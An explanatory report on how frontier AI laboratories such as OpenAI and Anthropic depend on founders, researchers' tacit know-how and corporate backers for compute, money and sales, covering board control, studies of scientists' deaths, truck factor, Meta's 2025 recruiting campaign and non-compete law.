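# How frontier AI laboratories depend on a few key people and on corporate backers

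## What it means to depend on a few people and a few companies

A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. Only a handful exist. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Google and Meta run laboratories inside much larger businesses, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Former OpenAI executives lead two American start-ups, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, and DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund. Each of these laboratories depends on a small group of founders and researchers, and most also depend on a few large companies for money, chips and customers.

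In May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI. Among other things, he had wanted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* that AI's future "still depends on a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures".

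Altman, Musk and a little-known engineer who can rescue a failing training run may all matter to their laboratories, but for unrelated reasons. A workable measure of a laboratory's dependence on a person or company is how much they could take away that it could not soon replace. By this measure, a key person is someone whose departure would set back a laboratory's work, funding or cohesion more than a replacement could soon repair. A corporate backer is a company that funds a laboratory, hosts its computing, sells its models, or does several of these.

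### What goes into a frontier model, and who can withhold it

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) lists specialised processors, cloud infrastructure, data, highly qualified labour, electricity, water and distribution channels among the requirements of frontier models. To work out who can withhold what from a laboratory, it is enough to consider compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), data, people and money.

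Compute is the input that a single company can most easily withhold. A laboratory needs it to train a model and again every time a customer uses that model, so an interruption disrupts its business immediately. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, discloses that it relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Having four suppliers limits the power of any one of them. But the chip manufacturing behind them is much more concentrated, with most of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips in Taiwan, chiefly at one manufacturer, TSMC, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports from the same filing. More generally, Marciniak notes that customers can have a choice of several models that all run on the same cloud or the same supplier's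 chips.

Data is harder to take back. A publisher can refuse to license new material or sue over old material, but a laboratory that already holds a copy can train on it again. No single supplier provides most of the text that a large model learns from.

People can leave at short notice and take their know-how with them, but the code, the chips and the trained model stay. A finished model keeps running after its designers resign, whereas it stops when the data centre shuts down. The loss of even a very good researcher therefore tends to show up late, in the quality of the next model, and outsiders may struggle to distinguish its effect from ordinary bad luck.

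Investors usually can't take back money they have already put into a laboratory, but there are exceptions. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reports that the $6.6 billion invested in OpenAI in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit business. The usual threat is to withhold the next instalment, and how much that matters depends on the laboratory's reserves. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026. It had $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within twelve months, so on those figures no investor could have quickly left it short of cash by withholding funds. Its total commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure,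 were about $895.4 billion, almost seven times its reserves. To meet them, it needs either years of growing revenue or much more capital.

### Depending on a person

A laboratory can depend on someone for tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down well enough for others to use. Anthropic cautioned investors that a training run may last weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, with "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" (quoted in Financial Express). An engineer who has watched several runs fail may recognise early signs of trouble in a graph and know which setting to change, without being able to explain fully why. If she resigns, her successor may have to learn the same thing through a few failed runs.

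A company can also depend on a person for cohesion, when staff and investors stay because that person stays, whatever the person knows about training models. The seven people who now control Anthropic's founder votes left OpenAI as a group in 2020, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that they have remained together since. Anthropic could lose a good part of its leadership if they quarrelled, but only one executive if a rival hired one of them. Cohesion also lets employees make an exit threat, in which they credibly threaten to leave together unless someone changes a decision. OpenAI's staff did this in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. Large companies can exploit cohesion through a licence-and-hire deal, in which they hire a start-up's leaders and license its technology without buying the start-up.

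A person can also have formal control, the legal power to appoint and remove directors or to decide a shareholder vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. They settle by majority how to cast it, so any four of them can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. A founder can keep this kind of power long after younger colleagues have surpassed his technical knowledge.

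One person may hold any of these without the others. Altman is the clearest case. He leads OpenAI but holds no direct equity in it. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line* reported in April 2026 that some shareholders had privately floated the board's chair, Bret Taylor, as a successor, although OpenAI's leaders and largest investors said they supported Altman. If that account is right, his position rests mostly on the confidence of staff and investors, and very little on votes. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Good documentation and capable deputies reduce dependence on tacit knowledge, but they don't reduce dependence on a founder whom nobody can outvote.

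### Depending on a company

Amazon's investment in OpenAI shows how a laboratory can depend on a backer for money. According to The Japan News' *OpenAI Gets $110 Billion in Funding from a Trio of Tech Powerhouses* (2026), Amazon committed $50 billion in February 2026 but paid only $15 billion at the start, with the other $35 billion subject to preset conditions. OpenAI did not publish the conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) relays a report that they require OpenAI to either list its shares or achieve "artificial general intelligence" (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Such conditions can let a backer influence a laboratory's plans even if it has no voting rights.

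Anthropic rents computing capacity from a direct competitor run by Elon Musk. It agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that contains xAI, up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, according to the prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Access to customers gets less attention than money or chips. Many businesses already buy computing from Amazon or Google and can add Claude to the same account, in which case the cloud company sends the bill and keeps a cut. Anthropic routed 47% of its 2025 sales through those two companies, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic contracts directly with these customers, so losing a marketplace would not mean losing all of them. The share may also have changed since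 2025, because Anthropic's revenue grew from about $4.6 billion that year to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its compute, sell its models and build competing ones. A serious quarrel with either could disrupt Anthropic's finances, data centres and sales at the same time, which is worse than depending on a different firm for each. But either backer would also damage its own investment by crippling Anthropic. The Tech Portal puts each company's stake at more than $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's share offering in November 2026.

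### Boards, votes and ownership

The legal power to dismiss a laboratory's leader normally belongs to its board of directors, a small group that oversees the company, appoints its chief executive, and approves its largest decisions without running the business from day to day. Shareholders usually elect the directors. To know who can remove a chief executive, one therefore also has to know who chooses the directors.

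A share usually carries both a vote and a claim on the company's profits and value, but companies can separate the two by creating classes of shares with different voting and economic rights. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, but together they own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26%. Microsoft's slightly larger stake gave it no say in choosing the board, because the Foundation alone appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

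Anthropic's founders may not control the board even with 50.1% of the votes, because those votes apply to the election of only three of its seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reads the prospectus as giving the Trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Trust would have to act through the directors it elects and can remove. However, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

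OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit US companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and the company has told investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for that reason. The legal form allows directors to do this, but it gives the public no vote. The board itself decides how to weigh the competing interests, as the Business Standard article stresses, so a public benefit corporation with a timid board may behave much like any other company.

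### The laboratories in December 2026

The table shows the situation as of December 2026, and each cell gives the date of its latest information. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek are less reliable than the rest because they reflect general public knowledge from 2025 or earlier, and leaders or investors may have changed since.

| Laboratory | Who leads it | Who funds or hosts it | Who can remove the leader |
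|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive (April 2026) | Microsoft (October 2025); Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank (February 2026) | The board of OpenAI Group, whose directors the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace (October 2025) |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive (November 2026) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and public shareholders, among others; SpaceXAI rents it compute (November 2026) | The board, on which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors (November 2026) |
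| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive (2025) | Alphabet, Google's parent company (2025) | Alphabet's leadership; internal terms not public (2025) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive (2025) | Meta's own revenue, mostly from advertising (2025) | The board, but Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes (2025) |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX (September 2026) | SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026 | Hard for anyone to do: the listing concentrated power with Musk, per The Straits Times (September 2026) |
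| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, chief executive (2025) | Venture investors led by Andreessen Horowitz; Nvidia (2025) | Full terms not public (2025) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, chief executive (2025) | Venture investors; Google supplies chips (2025) | Not public (2025) |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder (2025) | High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang co-founded (2025) | Liang appears to control it himself; full terms not public (2025) |

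The right-hand column records legal power, which is only useful to the extent that its holder can live with the consequences of using it. By 2024 Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI without getting a seat on its non-profit board. During the fight over Altman's dismissal, Confino (2023) observed that Microsoft could not tell OpenAI what to do. That was correct as a description of OpenAI's structure, but Altman was back in his job within days. Who prevails when the people a laboratory needs, its corporate backers and those who formally control it disagree?

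## How much of the capability rests on a few researchers

Researchers have the most power in a dispute with their board or backers when nobody else can do their work. Tacit knowledge is much of what makes them hard to replace, and it is difficult to study because experts often can't describe their own. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People who train large AI models make several kinds of decisions that no manual fully covers.

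### What people have to judge during training

A language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. Engineers track its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, which should fall during training. A full-size run uses so much compute that a laboratory can do very few. Researchers therefore try ideas on small models and scale up the ones they expect to work on a large model.

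Small experiments can mislead researchers. They often describe loss with a scaling law, L = E + aC^(−b), where C is the compute used in training, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b depend on the recipe. In an invented example, two recipes both have E = 1.7, and C is measured in multiples of the small experiment's compute. The first has a = 1.30 and b = 0.050, and the second has a = 1.32 and b = 0.055. In the small experiment, the first recipe has the lower loss, 3.00 against 3.02. With ten times the compute, its loss is still lower, but only by about 0.004, which chance differences between runs could easily hide. The curves cross at about 21 times the compute, and at 1,000 times the second recipe has the lower loss, 2.603 against 2.620. A team that simply scaled up the recipe that did best in its small experiments would have picked the worse one for its large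 run.

More experiments at intermediate sizes would have helped this team, but they also require compute, and a real laboratory has hundreds of possible changes that affect each other. Experts also get this wrong. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws that favoured spending most extra compute on bigger models. A DeepMind team concluded in 2022 that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. It attributed the disagreement partly to how the earlier experiments had lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) during a run, which had looked like a minor technical setting.

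Diagnosing a failing run takes a different skill. When the loss suddenly jumps, the cause may be bad data, a learning rate that is too high, a rounding problem, a software bug or a faulty chip. The engineers can wait for the model to recover, go back to a saved copy, change a setting or start again. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model describes about 20 such jumps during the largest run. The team went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before each jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The jumps seemed to come from the combination of particular data and a particular state of the model, because the same data caused no jump when the team trained on it from a different saved copy. An engineer could hardly have worked that out from the loss curve alone.

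Researchers must also decide what text to train the model on. If a laboratory can afford to train on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) and raises the share of computer code from 10% to 20%, it has to drop 1 trillion tokens of something else. The model will probably write better programs, but it may get worse at Portuguese, and the laboratory may have no test that detects this. Experiments on small models are only partly useful, because a small model may fail at hard mathematics whatever text it is trained on. Someone has to look through samples of the text and decide which test results to believe.

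### What ends up in code

Software can take over much of this work. A laboratory can store the exact settings of every run, write filters that reject junk text, and program alarms that stop a run and restart it from the last good copy of the model. Once Google's engineers found their remedy for jumps in the loss, any colleague could use it, and any competitor could too after they published it.

Often, only the researchers who worked on the code know the history behind it. An experienced researcher may remember that an abandoned idea failed only because of a bug and deserves another try. A settings file contains the learning rate the team chose, but rarely the others it tried or why it rejected them.

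*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) measures how much of this practical knowledge AI models have picked up from public papers, logs and code. It distinguishes between describing a component of training, implementing it, and predicting its effect on a run. The strongest models could often explain a result after the fact, and they matched settings to completed loss curves with 82–86% accuracy. But they couldn't reliably predict results. When they had to forecast the curves themselves, the matches based on their forecasts were close to chance.

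Good records may close some of that gap. In the same paper, a small model trained on fewer than a thousand logged runs matched the far larger Claude Opus 5 on loss curves. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* similarly uses AI models in other fields to infer experts' unwritten rules from their decisions and pass them on to novices. Both methods need a record of what people did, including what didn't work. Keeping such a record gives a laboratory some protection against resignations, although competitors would have reason to steal it.

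### What happens when a scientist dies

Comparing a laboratory's results before and after a researcher resigns is a poor way to measure her importance. People often leave because a project is already failing, so poor results afterwards may not be due to the departure. Economists have avoided this problem in other fields by studying unexpected deaths.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States and identified 112 who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. They followed the dead scientists' coauthors on medical-school faculties, a total of 5,267 scientist–coauthor pairs, and compared them with similar coauthors of elite scientists who had not died. They measured output by counting papers, weighting each by how often other researchers cite the average article in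 its journal.

The coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% on average. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of recovery. Coauthors who worked at the same place as the star did no worse than the rest, but the quarter whose research was closest to the star's lost about 12%. Coauthors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency did not lose more than others, which counts against the idea that coauthors mainly missed the star's influence over grants. The economists conclude that the coauthors lost a source of ideas, though they could not rule out every other kind of influence, such as favours from journal editors.

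Industrial inventors are a closer comparison for AI laboratories. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each to a living inventor with the same birth year and number of patent applications, then compared the two groups' co-inventors. Eight years after the death, co-inventors who had lost a partner earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by later citations, were down 15%.

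Most of that loss came from inventions the pair could no longer make together. The loss was larger where they had worked together intensively, and Jaravel and colleagues find that partnerships become more valuable with shared experience. Even a brilliant replacement would therefore need time to become as useful to the team as the person they replaced. But other inventors at the same employer, who had never patented with the person who died, showed no significant decline. Their patenting rose slightly, perhaps because they gained promotions or resources. The main comparison covered employers with fewer than 2,000 staff, and including larger ones gave similar results.

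### From dead scientists to departing engineers

The average star in the life-science study had 47 coauthors. If each of them lost 8% of their output, the total loss would equal the output of about four coauthors (47 × 0.08 = 3.8), on top of the star's own work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to thezvi, who cites its prospectus, so losing the work of four average employees would reduce its output by less than 0.1%.

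That sum probably understates the danger to a laboratory, because papers are largely separate projects, while many people at a laboratory depend on the same model. A biologist's bad decision harms only her own project, but a bad choice of training data for a frontier model affects everybody who works on or sells it. The effect of losing a key person therefore depends on how much of other people's work relies on her decisions, which neither study measures.

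Resignations are also less damaging than deaths because an engineer who resigns can usually hand over her work first. Azoulay and colleagues caution, too, that their result might not hold in research that relies more on equipment, as AI research does. But unlike an engineer who dies, one who resigns may take her knowledge to a competitor, so the laboratory could fall behind even if it loses little in absolute terms.

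The slow decline seems likely to occur at AI laboratories too, so a good model released soon after a researcher resigns is weak evidence that the resignation did no harm.

A star's absence can also help other researchers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a prominent life scientist died, collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published more. In the working-paper version, which covered 452 deaths, outsiders' publications rose by 8.6% on average, and the additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Something similar could happen in an AI laboratory if a powerful research chief had been blocking good ideas. It would be less automatic, because managers would have to give the newcomers compute, whereas outsiders can enter an academic field on their own initiative.

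### How many people would have to leave?

Software engineers measure how much a project depends on a few people by its truck factor, the smallest number of people whose loss would stall it. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them. At a hypothetical laboratory, six people might hold all the critical know-how.

| Skill | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the data mixture | Ana, Ben |
| Diagnosing failed runs | Ana, Chen |
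| Running thousands of chips together | Ben, Chen, Dana |
| Turning the trained model into an assistant | Dana, Eli |
| Testing the model | Ben, Eli, Farah |

If the project stalls as soon as one skill is missing, the truck factor is two, because losing Ana and Ben leaves nobody who can choose the data. If it stalls only when most of the skills are missing, the truck factor is four, because Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana would all have to leave. Hiring 1,000 people who have none of these skills would change neither figure. Teaching Dana to choose data, Eli to diagnose runs and Farah to build the assistant would raise the first figure from two to three.

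The chance of a stall also depends on whether people leave together. Suppose two researchers each have a 15% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that both leave that year is 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15). If they would only leave together, it is 15%. Relying on a few people is therefore much more dangerous in a laboratory whose senior staff joined as a group and might leave together.

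No frontier laboratory publishes enough for outsiders to calculate its truck factor. Engineers usually estimate it from records of who wrote which file, and such records would not show the contribution of a researcher who mainly talks colleagues out of bad experiments. The measure also does not account for the time it takes to relearn a skill. Losing the only two people who understand a piece of software does far more harm if a colleague needs nine months and several failed runs to learn it than if it takes two weeks.

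Contributor lists show roughly how many people work on a model. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, while Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 listed more than 3,000. Much of the difference comes from how generously each company gives credit and how many more people now work on infrastructure, safety and products. Even so, 31 people could not do today's work. The lists don't show how many of the 3,000 could have ruined the model with a bad decision. Anthropic's headcount is no better a guide, since it includes salespeople, lawyers and accountants.

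The supply of possible replacements is easier to estimate, at least in one industry. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used online CVs to estimate how many capable machine-learning researchers worked at 403 consultancies offering machine-learning services. They estimated roughly 1,100 among about 3.27 million employees, with an 80% confidence interval from about 250 to 3,200. They admit that CVs are an unreliable guide. The same method found only nine such researchers among the 2,000 people then at Anthropic, a figure they call implausibly low.

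Schons and colleagues also gave eight firms, not all of them from that sample, a three-day trial on a difficult task: implementing a technique that makes a model forget selected knowledge. Five did well enough to earn at least a conditional recommendation. But the researchers noticed that even highly competent consultancies preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior researcher, to define the goal and take responsibility for the direction of the research. With so few firms and only one task, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that good engineers are easier to replace than the people who decide what to work on.

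### How know-how moves between companies

Researchers change employers often enough that much of what one laboratory knows eventually reaches others. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced job changes between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They used a database of about 535 million employment records, identified AI jobs with 213 keywords, and counted a move as an AI move if the person left an AI job.

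AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the top tenth of recruiting companies increased their share of AI job moves from 55.8% to 73.0%. It was still less concentrated than hiring for other jobs, where the top tenth's share stayed at about 83%. In the United States and Europe, companies that had already hired many AI workers attracted slightly more than a proportional share of later AI hires.

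The leading companies in AI hiring changed often. Li and colleagues ranked companies using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so that a company scored highly if it hired from other high-scoring companies. In the United States, 72.6% of the top tenth of companies for AI jobs kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for other jobs.

The study can't establish how much frontier laboratories depend on a few researchers. It excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private throughout the period. It also defines AI jobs so broadly that Walmart and General Motors rank among the ten most central American companies. A one-standard-deviation rise in the ranking was associated with a company valuation about 2.3% higher the following year, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that good business prospects could have attracted both the workers and the investors.

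*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps about 60 named people and 40 organisations at the frontier. It traces nearly every important frontier model back through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from Google Brain, then one of Google's research groups. Chris Olah, for example, moved from Google Brain to OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, where his work on what happens inside models became a foundation of the company's safety research. Because the map mostly includes people who held prominent positions, it was bound to show a small, closely connected field, and it would miss an unknown engineer who learned the trade at a university and never gave an interview.

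Researchers who move between labs can also get too much credit. Fletcher and Khan note that Jared Kaplan's work on scaling laws at OpenAI became the basis of Anthropic's strategy after he co-founded the company. But OpenAI had published the formula, so any competitor could use it. If Kaplan's move gave Anthropic an advantage, that advantage presumably came from knowing when to trust the formula and what to try next.

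OpenAI does not seem to have depended entirely on the researchers who left to found Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab. Anthropic's founders had spent between two and four years at OpenAI before they left, and the founders of Thinking Machines Lab averaged about three to four. OpenAI went on training frontier models without them, which it could hardly have done if everything important had stayed in their heads. It must have had enough deputies, records or new recruits to carry on, however much the departures hurt it.

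### Newcomers that caught up quickly

Several new companies have caught up with the frontier quickly, which suggests that the knowledge needed to train a frontier model is not confined to a few people. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Fletcher and Khan think it was justified in claiming to have reached the frontier with Grok 3, released in February 2025. They give much of the credit to Colossus, a data centre with 100,000 specialised chips that went from concept to operation in 122 days. They think xAI's founding group had no coherent research programme, which would mean that its rise depended more on compute than on expertise. But its co-founder Igor Babuschkin had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, so the company had some expertise from the start.

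Fletcher and Khan call Mistral, a French company founded in May 2023, a partial exception to the pattern of laboratories descended from OpenAI. But its three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, where they had already worked with large budgets and experienced colleagues.

DeepSeek's success is harder to explain by experienced researchers changing jobs. In January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI had introduced o1 about four months earlier without publishing the method behind it. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had only ever studied and worked in China, so those researchers are unlikely to have learned the method by working at OpenAI.

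DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and relies on benchmark tests, which may overstate the ability of models whose developers have concentrated on similar problems. But even if the true lag were a year, it would be hard to believe that a handful of people held irreplaceable secrets for long.

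DeepSeek is better evidence than xAI or Mistral on whether individual researchers matter little or their knowledge simply spreads, because xAI and Mistral both had founders from established laboratories. DeepSeek's experience suggests that capable people with enough compute can develop most of the necessary know-how themselves. They still needed practice, which they got by training several earlier models before R1, and they drew on other laboratories' published research. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek also trained on answers from OpenAI's models, which would be a way of acquiring some of a laboratory's expertise without hiring anyone from it.

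Competitors also benefit from seeing that an approach works, even if the laboratory that developed it keeps the details secret. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could solve much harder problems by working through them at length, competitors knew the approach was worth devoting compute to. The researchers who first pursued it didn't have that assurance, and a laboratory that lost them might keep pace with its rivals for years but never again be first. Because customers can switch models easily, a lead of a few months may be worth billions of dollars. This helps explain why companies pay these researchers so much even though competitors will soon copy their discoveries.

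Secrets that competitors can reproduce within a year lose most of their value in that time, no matter who leaves with them. Good judgement about which experiment to run next stays valuable for longer, and it is most useful to an employer with enough compute to act on it. When a researcher leaves to teach, her lab loses that judgement, but when she joins a well-funded rival, a competitor also gains it.

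## How researchers and whole teams are hired away

A researcher who makes training more efficient is worth more to a laboratory that does more training. Suppose a laboratory spends C on compute in a year, and a recruit raises its efficiency by a fraction e, so that every chip does 1 + e times as much useful work. The laboratory could then get the same results for C/(1 + e), saving eC/(1 + e), or about eC when e is small.

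Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. A researcher who made that spending 1% more efficient would have been worth about $73 million that year. At a start-up with a compute budget of $100 million, the same improvement would be worth $1 million. A large laboratory can therefore outbid a small one for a researcher even if it is no better at recognising talent.

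Spending has since grown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. At that pace, a 1% saving would be worth about $179 million a year, but few people improve everything a laboratory runs. At least $5.93 billion of the bill went on training, research and internal use, where a 1% gain would be worth about $119 million a year. An engineer who made Claude 1% cheaper to run for customers would save about $48 million a year.

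These sums compare hiring a recruit with hiring nobody. If the recruit would achieve a 1% improvement and the next-best candidate 0.8%, the recruit adds only 0.2%, worth about $15 million on the 2025 figures. A laboratory also doesn't know e in advance. If it gives a candidate a one-in-ten chance of finding a 1% improvement, it should value her at about $7 million, unless it expects her to find several. The improvement may also depend on colleagues she would leave behind, as the studies of inventors who lost their partners suggest.

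Other omissions make the formula's result too low. An improvement can last for years if competitors don't copy it. It may also produce a better model, which can bring in far more money than cheaper training would save. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, and Tom's Hardware calculates that the company earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. Compute that an engineer frees up could therefore earn more than it cost. Hiring from a rival also weakens it, which may matter a great deal to a company that has fallen behind.

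### Meta's recruiting campaign in 2025

Meta had fallen behind other laboratories, and its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg then began approaching researchers at those laboratories himself. On 30 June he announced a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a staff memo that the press obtained. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, would lead it. The memo named 11 other recruits, seven of whom came from OpenAI. One of those seven, Shengjia Zhao, had helped to create ChatGPT and soon became the new group's chief scientist.

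The names of the researchers Meta hired are well documented. Meta has to publish the pay of only a few top executives, so nearly every figure for the researchers' pay comes from unnamed sources or from competitors.

| Reported offer | Where the figure comes from | What the people involved said |
|---|---|---|
| Signing bonuses of $100 million to OpenAI staff | Sam Altman, on a podcast in June 2025 | Lucas Beyer, one of the recruits, denied receiving one; Meta's technology chief said Altman was exaggerating |
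| Over $200 million across several years to Ruoming Pang of Apple | Bloomberg, from unnamed people | He joined |
| About $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, aged 24 | The New York Times, from unnamed people | He joined after refusing a smaller offer |
| Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years to Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines Lab | The Wall Street Journal, from unnamed people | He refused; Meta called the account inaccurate |

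Altman had a reason to exaggerate, since a high figure made Meta look desperate and those who stayed at OpenAI look principled. Meta had a reason to play the figures down, because its existing researchers earned much less. The reports on Pang and Deitke seem more reliable because several outlets gave similar accounts. But even these packages probably consisted mostly of shares, whose value depends on Meta's share price and on how long the recruit stays.

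The offers seem less strange when compared with Meta's other spending. Deitke's reported package averages $62.5 million a year. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, much of it on data centres, so he would justify his pay by making that investment less than a tenth of 1% more productive. This comparison overstates the case for his pay, because many of the machines in those data centres serve advertisements and are unrelated to his research.

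Altman said in June that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, but by July that was hard to defend. Tulloch changed his mind and joined Meta in October 2025. Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai left Google DeepMind together to open OpenAI's Zurich office, and only months later they moved together to Meta. Correlated departures like theirs make a laboratory's truck factor misleading.

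Some recruits left quickly. Wired reported in August 2025 that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Zhao reportedly came close to returning too before Meta gave him his title. Even a very large offer can't guarantee that a recruit will stay a month, though a few early exits don't show that the campaign failed.

Meta has since recruited people who build data centres as well as people who build models. In April 2026 the three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, left for Meta, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). OpenAI had slowed its own construction plans, while Meta was still building, which would appeal to people with their expertise. The article suggests that Meta might take over the expansion of a Stargate site in Texas.

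### What keeps researchers in place

The strongest financial tie is usually unvested equity, shares that an employer has promised but an employee loses if she leaves too soon. A typical grant vests over four years, and she gives up more by leaving early if the company's value has risen. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion a little over a year later, nearly 16 times as much. Suppose an engineer received $4 million of shares in March 2025, vesting evenly over four years. By June 2026 she would have earned $1.25 million of them at the original price. The remaining $2.75 million would have grown to about $43 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. A rival would have to offer her more than that for her to gain financially by moving.

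Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so an employee can own a valuable stake and still be unable to buy a house. Laboratories therefore arrange for staff to sell shares to investors. OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. Such sales remove one reason to resign, but they also give people enough money to leave whenever they like. A stock market listing does the same on a larger scale. Fortune expected Anthropic's listing to make hundreds of its employees millionaires, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that staff could sell equity they had earned. It is hard to predict whether they will stay after selling it.

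Belief in a laboratory's mission may keep people from leaving for more money. Dario Amodei said in July 2025 that many Anthropic employees had turned down Meta, and that he would not match individual offers because doing so would be unfair to their colleagues. The venture capital firm SignalFire had estimated that May that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These data predate Meta's hiring campaign. They also don't show whether people stayed out of loyalty or for money, since Anthropic's employees held shares that were rising very fast. Retention during a long fall in the share price would be a fairer test of loyalty.

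### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

Since the 19th century, California courts have refused to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar people from joining a competitor for some period after they leave, against ordinary employees. A law that took effect in 2024 extends this protection to employees who signed such clauses outside the state. California employers can still forbid employees to take confidential files or to work for a competitor while employed. But an OpenAI researcher can start at Anthropic the day after she resigns, and she usually does not have to give notice.

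Laboratories can't legally agree not to recruit each other's staff. In 2010 the US Department of Justice accused Apple, Google and other technology companies of making such agreements and required them to stop. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees.

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce noncompete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers carried ideas from one employer to the next. Anthropic's founders could hardly have started the company as they did if OpenAI had been able to keep them out of the industry for a year.

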